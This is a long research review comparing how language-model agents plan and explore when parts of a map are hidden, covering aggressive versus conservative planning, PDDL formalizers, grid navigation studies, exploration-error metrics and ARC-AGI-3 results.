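DeepSeek-Flash saved 0.14 calls per problem by planning aggressively but had 3.07 more failed attempts. The call totals already include the extra call each failure causes, so the saving was worthwhile only if any other harm from each failure was equivalent to less than about a twentieth of a model call. For the other two models, the limit was about three tenths of a call.

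On longer routes, the aggressive planners failed more often but also saved more calls. Averaged over the three models, they failed 1.93 times on two-move problems and 4.24 times on problems of five or six moves, while their saving grew from 0.21 calls to 1.38. The conservative planners stayed below 0.1 failures at every length.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one model, DeepSeek-Flash. In three runs, its aggressive planner failed 3.10, 2.98 and 2.82 times per problem, and its conservative planner failed 0.03, 0.01 and 0.00 times. The variation between runs is much smaller than the difference between planners.

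### What accurate statistics change

In another condition, the aggressive planners also received ten statements about how often particular rooms are connected. Five of these connections hold in more than 80% of layouts and five in less than 20%. With this prior, the aggressive planners' failures fell by 38% to 53%, and they made 41% to 43% fewer calls than the conservative planners. The penalty per failure at which the two approaches break even rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 model calls. Guessing is then reasonable wherever a rejected move does little harm.

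The benefit was smaller on longer routes, which usually rely on more assumptions at once. On two-move problems, the statistics reduced the aggressive planners' failures from 1.93 to 0.83. On four-move problems, failures fell only from 4.00 to 3.05, although this figure is uncertain because there were only 13 such problems.

The conservative agents in this comparison received no statistics and also avoided relying on unobserved connections, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated. A cautious agent could have used the statistics to decide which observed exit to try first, without relying on any connection it had not seen. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such an agent, and that doing so would help separate the value of the information from the value of committing to it. Some of the reduction in calls may therefore be possible without the extra failures.

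An experiment on object locations supports this possibility. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than in others. With ten possible places, for example, their formula puts the object in the most likely one about 42% of the time. A separate program kept a probability for each place, set it to zero if the agent searched there and didn't find the object, and rescaled the rest. The agent could ask this program where the object might be.

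Some agents received the possible places with their probabilities, and others received the same places in random order with no numbers. Within the 30-action limit, both groups solved about the same number of tasks, but the agents with probabilities solved them sooner. These agents used the probabilities to order their search, and the program dropped each possibility once an observation ruled it out. The experiment did not hide doors. Its probabilities were accurate, so it does not show what happens when they are misleading.

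### Why the formalizers failed

Huang and colleagues assigned each of the formalizers' failed attempts to one of four categories:

- **Unusable PDDL:** the model produced no solvable file after three revisions, or the plan contained an action that the simulator could not read.
- **Wrong location:** the file put the agent in a room where it was not, usually because the model had copied the starting room instead of updating it.
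- **Contradicted fact:** the rejected move conflicted with a connection that the model had been given or had observed.
- **Wrong assumption:** the rejected move relied on a connection that the agent had not observed.

The table shows the average number of failures per problem with all connections hidden.

| Model | Strategy | Unusable PDDL | Wrong location | Contradicted fact | Wrong assumption | Total |
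|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | Aggressive | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 3.11 |
| | Aggressive, with statistics | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 2.03 |
| | Conservative | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.59 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Aggressive | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 2.38 | 2.89 |
| | Aggressive, with statistics | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 1.29 | 2.11 |
| | Conservative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
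| Qwen3.8-27B | Aggressive | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.67 | 2.88 |
| | Aggressive, with statistics | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 2.10 |
| | Conservative | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

When aggressive formalizers had no statistics, wrong assumptions caused 58% to 82% of their failures. Giving them statistics reduced these failures by 42% to 46% in every model, while conservative formalizers had no such failures.

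The aggressive formalizers also contradicted known facts about once in every two problems, which the conservative formalizers almost never did. They were overwriting evidence as well as filling gaps in it with unverified assumptions. This may be because an aggressive formalizer writes a complete new map after each failure, so it has repeated chances to lose or alter something it had observed. A conservative formalizer mostly adds to a file that has worked so far.

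Two models had difficulties unrelated to assumptions. DeepSeek-Flash's errors in tracking the agent's room also affected the control condition, where one mistake ended the run. There it solved only 69% of the problems with the conservative strategy, compared with 100% with the aggressive one. Qwen3.8-27B had trouble with PDDL. It solved about three quarters of the hidden-connection problems with either strategy, and the share of its files that were unusable is close to the share of problems it left unsolved. Its planners solved every problem.

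The extra caution added more calls for the formalizers than for the planners. The conservative formalizers averaged 5.84, 4.91 and 4.68 calls per problem, in the order of the table, while the aggressive ones without statistics averaged 4.20, 3.90 and 4.46.

### Do models treat statistics as facts?

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had followed their instructions, by measuring how often they used connections they had never observed. They report the percentage of plans with at least one such connection for planners, but the percentage of all connections in the PDDL files that were never observed for formalizers, so a planner's figure cannot be compared with a formalizer's.

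More than half of the aggressive planners' plans used an unobserved connection, and at least 30% of the connections in the aggressive formalizers' files were unobserved. Both figures were close to zero for the conservative agents. These figures include unobserved connections that happened to exist.

When the aggressive formalizers received statistics, a larger share of their unobserved connections came from the list, and they used the high-probability connections far more than the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat the supplied priors nearly as facts.

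This pattern alone does not show a mistake. The prompt required the models to fill every gap, and a PDDL file must either include a connection or leave it out. A formalizer that must choose one map should include a connection that is 84% likely to exist and omit one that is 16% likely to exist. The same map could therefore come from a model that estimates these probabilities correctly or from one that ignores the uncertainty.

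Over-reliance on the statistics shows more clearly when an observation conflicts with them. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes went back to assuming that a likely connection existed after seeing that it did not. A model that treated 84% as a probability would have dropped such a connection for good. Gemini-3-Flash contradicted known facts 0.47 times per problem without statistics and 0.79 times with them. These contradictions made up 16% of its failures without statistics and 37% with them. However, the other two models had slightly fewer contradictions with statistics than without, so the clearest sign of over-reliance comes from one run of one model.

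The control condition provides further evidence, because its text already listed every connection and the statistics could add nothing useful. With the statistics, the aggressive formalizers' success fell from 100% to 94% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 98% to 91% for Gemini-3-Flash, while Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 83%. Contradictions of known facts rose from zero to 0.05, 0.06 and 0.01 per problem, respectively. The effect was small, but DeepSeek-Flash's success also fell in both repeat runs, by two and five percentage points.

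The wording of the prompts may have contributed. The statistics appeared under the heading "Common Sense Knowledge", which could lead a model to trust them, and no prompt included instructions for weighing a percentage against an observation.

The statistics were also exactly accurate, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the same 100 problems they used for testing. A connection with a stated probability of 84% was present in 84 of those problems. They did not test incorrect statistics, so their warning that over-reliance on them would be harmful is an inference from how the models used accurate ones.

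### How much the instructions explain

The aggressive agents made assumptions because the prompt told them to. Their three failures per problem show how often this policy leads to failure, but not how often a model would assume connections without that instruction.

A hybrid version called "free" comes closer to measuring that. Its prompt lets the model choose between setting a nearer subgoal and inferring what is missing. Another hybrid, called "fixed", starts with aggressive planning and switches to conservative planning after a certain number of failed attempts. The table gives the results for planners.

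| Model | Hybrid | Failures, no statistics | Calls, no statistics | Failures, with statistics | Calls, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | Free | 1.08 | 4.07 | 1.32 | 2.48 |
| | Fixed | 1.71 | 4.22 | 1.01 | 2.71 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Free | 2.16 | 3.63 | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| | Fixed | 1.65 | 3.92 | 1.09 | 2.90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Free | 1.18 | 3.96 | 1.39 | 2.50 |
| | Fixed | 1.63 | 4.11 | 1.06 | 2.99 |

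When the models could choose freely and had no statistics, they all failed more often than under the conservative prompt and less often than under the aggressive one. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B had well under half as many failures as under the aggressive prompt. Gemini-3-Flash was much closer to its aggressive-prompt figure, at 2.16 compared with 2.69. The models therefore differ in how readily they assume connections when the prompt permits it.

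Given statistics, all three models behaved almost exactly like aggressive planners. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B made about a third fewer calls but failed slightly more often than without them, even though the statistics were accurate. The statistics seem to have changed the models' strategy as well as the quality of their guesses.

When the models acted as formalizers with a free choice and no statistics, they failed 3.30, 2.70 and 2.85 times per problem, about as often as the aggressive formalizers. Having to write a map for a solver may encourage a model to fill in the missing parts, because a map without a route to the coin needs a different goal.

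Even the free prompt mentions inference as an option, so its results do not show what a model would do with no instruction about missing information. The conservative prompt both forbids assumptions and suggests a subgoal, so the study cannot separate the effects of these two instructions.

Coin Collector is also a lenient test, because a rejected move never locks a door behind the agent or damages anything. If each rejected move broke a piece of equipment, the failure counts would be the same, but a different strategy would be sensible.

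### Changing strategy after a failure

The fixed hybrid was useful for planners with statistics. Compared with aggressive planning, it reduced failures by 28% to 35% and added 0.24 to 0.39 calls per problem. Without statistics, there was little reason to use it. DeepSeek-Flash made 4.22 calls and failed 1.71 times with the hybrid, while the conservative planner needed 4.23 calls and almost never failed.

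The same idea did worse with DeepSeek-Flash as the formalizer. Without statistics, the fixed hybrid averaged 3.68 failures and 6.31 calls and solved 94% of the problems, so both the conservative and the aggressive formalizer beat it on all three measures. The model recorded the wrong room for the agent far more often than in conservative formalization alone, and changing strategy halfway helps only if the agent's recorded location is still correct at that point.

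Huang and colleagues therefore also recommend conservative planning whenever no useful prior is available, and the fixed planner as a compromise when failures and model calls both matter.

### The household problems

In the modified ALFWorld problems, each of the five rooms contains three objects and three pieces of furniture or containers, and four hidden connections join the rooms without forming a loop. An agent may make 20 attempts. The agents received no statistics, but they could use the names of rooms and objects to draw on what they had learned about houses in training.

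| Model | Method | Problems solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | Aggressive planner | 98% | 2.83 | 3.81 |
| | Conservative planner | 100% | 1.33 | 5.69 |
| | Aggressive formalizer | 75% | 10.65 | 12.34 |
| | Conservative formalizer | 63% | 11.58 | 24.41 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aggressive planner | 100% | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| | Conservative planner | 100% | 0.14 | 5.89 |
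| | Aggressive formalizer | 26% | 3.07 | 6.20 |
| | Conservative formalizer | 30% | 5.29 | 18.26 |

Aggressive planning reduced these planners' calls by a third or more but caused more failures, a trade-off similar to the one in Coin Collector with statistics. Huang and colleagues attribute the reduction in calls to common sense the models learned in training.

The design of the houses limits what that common sense could have been about. Their objects and containers came from existing ALFWorld scenes, but each of the 100 problems connected the rooms differently. Five labelled rooms can be joined without a loop in only 125 ways, so the problems use most of the possible layouts, including many that would be unusual in a real house. In such houses, knowing that bedrooms usually open onto hallways would help little, but knowing where people keep slippers could help more. Some of the saving may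 also come from combining several routine steps, such as going to a drawer, opening it and taking something out, into one plan.

DeepSeek-Flash's conservative planner failed 1.33 times per problem, far more than in Coin Collector. For both models, the conservative formalizers failed more often than the aggressive ones and made two to three times as many calls. Caution about unseen facts could not make up for the difficulty of describing the environment, which has ten types of action, compared with two in Coin Collector. The study classified the causes of failure only for Coin Collector, so it does not establish what went wrong here.

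Qwen3.8-27B's low failure counts are misleading when it acts as the formalizer. The aggressive version left 74% of the problems unsolved but averaged only 3.33 of a possible 20 attempts, so most of its unsuccessful runs must have ended early, before more failures could accumulate. Failure counts are a fair way to compare how cautious methods are only if the methods solve a similar share of the problems.

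Gemini-3-Flash attempted only ten household problems with each method. Its aggressive and conservative planners both solved all ten. The aggressive planner had 4.0 failures and used 5.0 calls, while the conservative planner had 1.5 failures and used 4.7 calls. The conservative planner did better on both measures, but ten problems are too few to establish this as an exception.

### Comparison with programs that use no language model

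Huang and colleagues also ran four conventional programs on the Coin Collector problems. All of them eventually found every coin.

| Program | Attempts as reported | Actions | Solved in first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route on the full map | 1.00 | 4.09 | 100% |
| Frontier search | 6.09 | 7.15 | 0% |
| Shortest route on a guessed map | 5.99 | 13.60 | 3% |
| Random walk weighted by statistics | 5.34 | 62.75 | 53% |

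Frontier search goes to the nearest room that it has seen from a neighbouring room but not yet entered, then plans again. It never relies on an unseen connection, so the simulator should never reject its moves. It should therefore need exactly one attempt per problem under the definition used for the language models. The reported 6.09 attempts appear to be routes to unvisited rooms. The 7.15 actions fit this reading, at about one move per route plus one action to take the coin.

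Huang and colleagues conclude that the programs without the full map needed more attempts than all the language-model methods. For frontier search, it is fairer to compare against the number of model calls the conservative planners made, which was 4.23 to 4.45 per problem. The models still did better, but they also knew which room held the coin and could go straight there when they saw it next door. Frontier search did not have this information, so its result does not show that a language model explores better than a simple program with the same knowledge.

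The program that guesses a map matches the aggressive planners more closely, because it has the coin's location and its attempts end when the simulator rejects a move. Without statistics, the aggressive planners needed 3.61 to 4.09 attempts, about two fewer than the program.

Guessing also led to more actions. The program with the guessed map took almost twice as many actions as frontier search and more than three times as many as the shortest possible route. Huang and colleagues do not report action counts for the language models, so plans that saved calls may also have added walking. For a robot, the extra walking could easily outweigh the benefit of fewer calls.

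### Other experiments on plan length

The two kinds of planner in Coin Collector would have looked the same if judged only by problems solved. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, argues that success rates don't capture this trade-off and that researchers should also measure wasted actions, reaction delays and the cost of running the model. It says that how long an agent should act before looking again is an open question, and that the answer probably depends on the situation. For example, an agent might move freely through predictable space but check sooner when it is uncertain or about to do something irreversible.

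Long plans work well when a wrong guess does little harm. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions that required several database queries or Wikipedia searches. With each model, one agent planned all its queries in advance and planned again only if one failed, while another chose one query at a time. Choosing one query at a time did not consistently improve accuracy, and planning in advance generally used a third to a half as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

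A full plan in this setting can also rest on unverified assumptions, such as that a database field is called "employees" when its real name is "employee_counts". In the main experiment, the query tool looked for the closest matching name, so many wrong guesses did no harm. When Otani and colleagues switched this matching off, both kinds of agent usually lost similar amounts of accuracy. They limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and say that planning one step at a time may still be better in exploratory or uncertain environments.

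The results also show that models do not always use frequent feedback. On one set of database questions, Gemini-3-Flash answered 84.5% correctly with full plans and 69.1% one step at a time. Working one step at a time, it repeated an identical query on 29.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% when it planned in full, often after the query had failed or returned nothing. Qwen3-235B-A22B did better one step at a time on the Wikipedia questions, answering 61.5% correctly, compared with 51.7% with full plans.

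Two experiments in partially observable worlds support different conclusions about how often an agent should revise its plan. In one, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (*Learning When to Plan*, 2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. They tested it on a network of locations that the agent could see only locally, and in Crafter, a grid world where it gathers materials and makes tools. An intermediate interval worked best in both. They argue that constant replanning makes an agent change its mind and retrace its steps. Their agent still received every observation and chose each action separately, so an old plan could influence it without committing it to a fixed series of moves.

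*PilotRL* (2025) found that more frequent plan updates worked better in BabyAI. A trained 8-billion-parameter model's success fell by 14.96% when it updated its plan every five steps instead of at every step. Its routes averaged 24.5 steps with an update every five steps, compared with 18.2 with an update every two. However, the model had been trained with an update at every step, so the longer intervals also tested how well it coped with an unfamiliar routine.

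## What agents do when they explore a grid with a limited view

An agent that chooses one move at a time, and sees more of the map after each move, commits to less than an agent that writes a whole plan. It can still rely on assumptions about cells it has not seen, because every move takes it towards some parts of the map and away from others. A false assumption may cause only a detour and no rejected action, which makes it easy to confuse with other kinds of poor exploration.

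### Nine models in a partly hidden grid

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests nine models on steering a simulated robot through text grids of 19 by 21 cells. The map marks walls, free cells, the robot and the goal, and shows a question mark for every cell the robot has not seen. Each move reveals the 5 by 5 square around the robot, and revealed cells stay on the map. At each step, the model has the current map, the robot's coordinates and a record of the previous step, and answers with up, down, left or right. It is not allowed to write code or use tools.

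In the navigation task, the robot has to reach a goal whose position and immediate surroundings are visible from the start. The exploration task has no goal, and the robot has to uncover the whole grid. A run ends after 400 steps, about one for each cell.

There are three layouts:

- **Easy:** a single barrier stands in the way, and the robot can go round either end.
- **Medium:** an S-shaped channel leads to the goal, with shallow dead-end bays along it.
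- **Hard:** a nearly symmetrical maze has many branches and dead ends. The shortest routes start to the left and right, while the way straight up is slightly longer.

The captions of the results tables list the shortest routes as 26, 25 and 24 steps, but the paper's discussion gives 24 for the medium layout and 26 for the hard one. The models date from 2024 to August 2025. Each model ran once with instructions alone and once with five added examples of moves. The table shows how often the models reached the goal with the examples, with the average number of steps in successful runs in brackets.

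| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (44) | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (28) | 100% (46) | 100% (40) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (28) | 0% | 100% (50) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% (37) | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% (91) | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% (160) | 8% (183) | 54% (123) |
| Mistral-Large | 23% (149) | 0% | 15% (168) |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% (93) | 0% | 0% |
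| Qwen3-QwQ-32B | 8% (195) | 31% (122) | 15% (114) |

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every run, with or without examples. On the medium layout, GPT-5 took 48 steps without examples and 44 with them, compared with a shortest route of 25.

GPT-5-mini failed every run on the medium layout but solved the harder maze every time. Yet in the exploration task it uncovered 99% of the medium layout without examples and all of it with them, so it could get through the channel. It may have kept entering the bays to reach the visible goal, but Sandfuchs and colleagues do not describe where those runs got stuck. They take the uneven results as a hint that the models' skill transfers poorly between wall layouts.

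Sandfuchs and colleagues also conclude that training in step-by-step reasoning predicts success better than model size does. The evidence is mixed, because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B are also reasoning models and did badly. The three successful models all come from OpenAI, and the researchers think these models may have been trained on similar tasks. Each layout was tested on only one map. The captions give 13 runs per result, although some success rates without examples, such as 30%, fit ten runs better.

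The shortest route is a strict standard, since only an agent that already knew the map could be sure of following it. A conventional program such as D\* Lite would probably have made some detours too. Sandfuchs and colleagues compared the models only with random moves and the shortest route, so their results do not show how many of GPT-5's extra steps a better explorer could have avoided.

### Heading straight for the goal

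In the maze, many models started by going straight up through the central columns. With a 5 by 5 view, this looks like the shortest path to the goal. It is the shortest only if the unseen cells further up are open, so the behaviour resembles the free-space assumption in robotics. The prompt also asks for the shortest path, so the models had a reason to try the direct route first. The first few steps are a reasonable guess, and the mistake is keeping to it after walls appear.

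Sandfuchs and colleagues found that the models tended to move up and right on all three layouts. The moves alone do not show that the models assumed anything, because in the maze a habit of moving up would lead to the same first moves as a belief that the way ahead is open. The study did not test the models on an upside-down maze, which would separate the two explanations because the habit would then take the robot away from the goal.

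Models also commit early in tasks that don't involve direction. *Failing to Explore* (2026) includes a search task in which a model queries points one by one to find the highest value. The models often settled on a local peak and spent most of their remaining queries around it. Simple programs that explored first and then exploited what they had found did better on every task and every query limit. The detailed analysis used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

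Training may contribute to this. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents roam through text environments without a task and measured what share of a set list of places, objects and states they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks, it found 18.8%.

### Loops and collisions

Many failures in the nine-model study can be explained without a false belief about the map. The preference for moving up and right was strongest in the exploration task, where there was no goal in that direction. Without examples, six of the nine models uncovered less of the easy and medium layouts than random moves did. Random moves uncovered 54% of the easy layouts and 46% of the medium ones, while Llama-3.3-70B uncovered 35% and 16%.

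Many of these runs ended in a corner with walls above and to the right, both shown on the map. The model repeated the same few moves there for tens of steps, and sometimes for more than a hundred. Such loops are likely because the model receives only the current map and the last step. When a move reveals nothing new, the model soon receives the same input again, with no record of how often it has been there. Sandfuchs and colleagues chose the short history because longer ones had led to more looping and distraction.

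*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also reports that even frontier models did poorly in partly hidden grids and backtracked needlessly, which is partly why it uses fully visible ones.

The robot sees two cells in every direction, so it always sees a neighbouring cell before trying to enter it. Every wall it hits is therefore already on the map, and no collision can come from a guess about an unseen cell. Only GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had few or no collisions, and only in the navigation task.

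*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a grid with a block of lava. The agent located the lava and correctly went below it and then to the right, but it miscounted its own column and moved up too early, which ended the run.

### Do agents pay to find out?

In the nine-model study, every move automatically revealed whatever was nearby. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a game in which the agent must use energy to get some information. The agent again has a 5 by 5 view and has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. Some tiles are latent, which means the agent can see that a tile is there but not what it is. Two actions use energy to reveal more. MEASURE turns nearby latent tiles into ordinary ones, such as empty floor, a key fragment or a hazard, and SCAN widens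 the view for one step. An agent with little energy is more likely to fail when it tries to move.

The game is also difficult because some observations are wrong, hazards spread, conditions change every 25 steps, and the agent is moved to another tile every 50 steps. The table shows the share of 50 games each model won at each grid size and the average number of steps in those wins.

| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
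|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

These models date from April to December 2025. All except Qwen3 spent resources on gathering information at the start of a game and then almost stopped. This is questionable in a world that keeps changing, because early observations go out of date. Qwen3 hardly measured or scanned. It spent many of its early steps, and most of its energy, on triggering tiles with unknown effects.

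GPT-5 mini paid for the most information and had the shortest winning games at every grid size, but it won the fewest games of the four stronger models on the two smaller grids. The step counts exclude lost games, so its wins may be short partly because of which games it won. The results do not show whether paying for more information would have helped the other models.

In a further test, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka removed the other difficulties and varied only the share of latent tiles. As the share rose, GPT-5 mini went from never measuring to measuring 2.6 times on average. It did poorly with few latent tiles and much better with many, and they think this suggests that it investigates only when the uncertainty is obvious. GPT-5.2 did much worse once there were any latent tiles, while Gemini 3 Pro still performed fairly well. These patterns are tentative because each setting had five games,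 so one win changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

MEASURE is also an imperfect stand-in for checking an assumption. The game sets a latent tile's type at random when the agent measures it, so an agent that plans on the tile being empty floor is assuming something that is not yet true or false. The default map also contains only two key fragments, and the agent has to get the third some other way, such as from a latent tile. It may therefore measure to find a key rather than to check its route. The prompt also includes an instruction to act robustly under uncertainty, so the results do not show how much the agent would look without that encouragement.

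### Measuring wasted exploration

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for moves that no sensible strategy would include. In their grid, the agent learns at each cell which directions are open. It does not know where the task items are or how they depend on one another. To complete an item, the agent must be in its cell after completing its prerequisites. An item is ready if the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites.

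What the agent should do depends on what it has found:

| Situation | Sensible move |
|---|---|
| No item is ready | Explore: head for a reachable cell it has not visited |
| The final goal is ready | Go to the goal |
| Other items are ready and no reachable cell is left to explore | Go to one of those items |
| Other items are ready and there are still cells to explore | Either |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a sensible destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This test is too lenient when there are several destinations, because an agent that wanders back and forth is always getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a stale score, S, for the path since the agent last entered a new cell or completed an item:

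S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate loops in the path, which equals the number of different connections used, minus the number of different cells visited, plus one. The term e counts every use of a connection beyond the second, and n counts every visit to a cell beyond the second. If there are several destinations, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

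Suppose an agent in the middle of a familiar corridor steps up, back, down and back again. The fourth move brings it to the middle cell for the third time, so S rises from 0 to 1 and the move counts as an error. One trip into a dead end and back does not raise S, since exploring often requires it.

Park and colleagues count an error as an exploration error if the agent should have been exploring, as an exploitation error if it should have been going to a known item, and as both if either would have been sensible. They divide each total by the number of steps at which that kind of move was appropriate.

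Park and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-4.1 (April 2025) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026), with a limit of three steps per passable cell. Models with fewer exploration errors solved far more tasks. A linear fit to the logarithm of the exploration error explains 94.7% of the variation in success between models, compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors. They acknowledge that part of this follows from the design, because an agent cannot complete items it has not found. An agent that gets stuck also keeps making errors until it runs out of steps.

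An agent can have a low exploration error and still rely on unverified assumptions. For example, it could search the wrong side of the map because of a false hunch and make no errors, as long as it kept entering new cells. An agent with no false beliefs can still score badly if it walks in circles.

A trial with a memory summary suggests that many of the failures occurred because the agents lost track of what they had observed. At every step, a simple program gave the agent a list of the cells it had visited, the reachable cells it had not visited, the obstacles and the items that were ready. The list contained only information the model had already received. With it, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%.

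Instructions had a smaller effect. GPT-4.1 solved 80% of the tasks when a sentence was added to its instructions to prioritize unvisited cells, and 50% when the added sentence was to prioritize items it had already found.

The items in the main experiment have random names such as D7UX, so a model cannot use what it learned in training to guess their locations. In a smaller test with 20 runs per condition, Park and colleagues compared random names with cooking terms such as "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta". The cooking terms raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, but its exploration errors rose from 0.181 to 0.241 per relevant step and its exploitation errors fell from 0.091 to 0.015. Familiar names thus helped GPT-4.1 explore but led Gemini to favour what it had already found. Park and colleagues warn that a model may wrongly assume that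 related ingredients, such as pasta sauce and cheese, are close together.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every task, but they did not always explore in the same way. In the second half of a run, Gemini 3.1 Pro often went through unvisited cells on its way to a known item. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 kept to familiar cells although a route through new ones was at least as short. The new route would have given it more information without extra steps, but that information has no value once only the goal is left to reach.

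### Shorter reach in simulated houses

*ProcWorld* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in houses of up to ten rooms, where they have 50 steps to find household objects and, for example, clean, heat or put them away. The paper varies how far an agent can reach. With unlimited reach, an agent can go directly to any object, as in the original ALFWorld. With a reach of 3 or 1.5 metres, it can go only to nearby objects and spots, and has to keep moving to discover what lies beyond them.

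For the strongest models, the success rate fell from 81.19% with unlimited reach to 38.03% at 3 metres and 19.12% at 1.5 metres. The average number of steps rose from 18.5 to 36.8 and then to 43.4. Across all the models, movement made up 54% of actions with unlimited reach and 76% at 1.5 metres.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to partial observability, but a shorter reach also makes every journey longer, while the limit stays at 50 steps. Even an agent that knew the whole house would need more steps with a reach of 1.5 metres. To show how much of the decline came from missing information, the experiment would need to include short-reach agents with a complete map.

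It did give some of them a map of places they had already visited, which let them return to those places directly. This raised the average success rate only from 14.02% to 14.45% at 3 metres, and from 6.08% to 6.73% at 1.5 metres. (These averages are lower because they include the weaker models.) The map could save an agent from retracing its steps, but it contained nothing about rooms the agent had not seen. The 12 language models in these tests were open-weight models from 2024, with at most 72 billion parameters.

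### Failures with the whole map in view

Models can also fail to navigate when they are given the whole map. In LLM-BabyBench, Choukrani and colleagues described entire BabyAI grids to models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked for a list of actions that would take the agent to a given place. On the smallest grids, with at most seven obstacles, the best reasoning models succeeded nearly 80% of the time. No model reached 50% on the medium or large grids. On the largest, with up to 180 obstacles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at about 20%. There were only five maps per size.

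A model that loses track of its own position can plan a move into a wall even if it has no false beliefs about where the walls are. A separate task tested how well models track position by giving them a list of actions and asking where the agent would end up and which way it would face. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 97.5% of the time on the easiest levels and 82.5% on the hardest. On the same levels, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers fell from 97.5% to 37.2%.

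In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability*, Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe (2026) tested teams of three agents that move between rooms and defuse five bombs. Each agent receives the full map of rooms and corridors every turn, but has to visit a bomb to learn about it. Agents can share what they find by chat. The highest possible score is 90.

| Model | Rooms | Valid actions | Score |
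|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 5 | 94% | 90 |
| | 16 | 99% | 90 |
| | 53 | 95% | 83 |
| | 100 | 90% | 20 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 91% | 90 |
| | 53 | 87% | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 63% | 80 |
| | 53 | 13% | 7 |

With o4-mini (April 2025), the score stayed at 90 on maps of up to 16 rooms and fell to 20 on maps of 100 rooms. The agents had no reason to guess about corridors, since the map listed them all. Gama and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the difficulty of planning routes from a long text description. Lack of time may also have contributed, because larger maps take longer to search and the limit was 100 rounds at every size.

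A study that hides the map therefore also needs to test the same model with the same map fully visible. Huang and colleagues did this in Coin Collector, but the nine-model study did not, so some of the failures it reports might also have occurred on a fully visible grid.

### The newest models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and later models do far better on at least one kind of interactive grid task. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goal the agent has to work out by acting.

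Memory had a large effect on the scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense old history instead of losing it. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. As with the memory summary in the study by Park and colleagues, part of what had looked like poor exploration was forgetting.

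*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special harness of this kind, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

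In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model did better than humans on 96% of the levels. The model kept compact notes on the state of each game and what each control did. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but asks how robust this ability is.

These scores suggest that the newest models may not loop in corners as the models of 2025 did. They are weaker evidence about unverified assumptions, because ARC-AGI-3 hides rules and goals rather than the walls, doors or room contents hidden in the navigation studies. Its scores also do not record whether a model tested a guess before relying on it.

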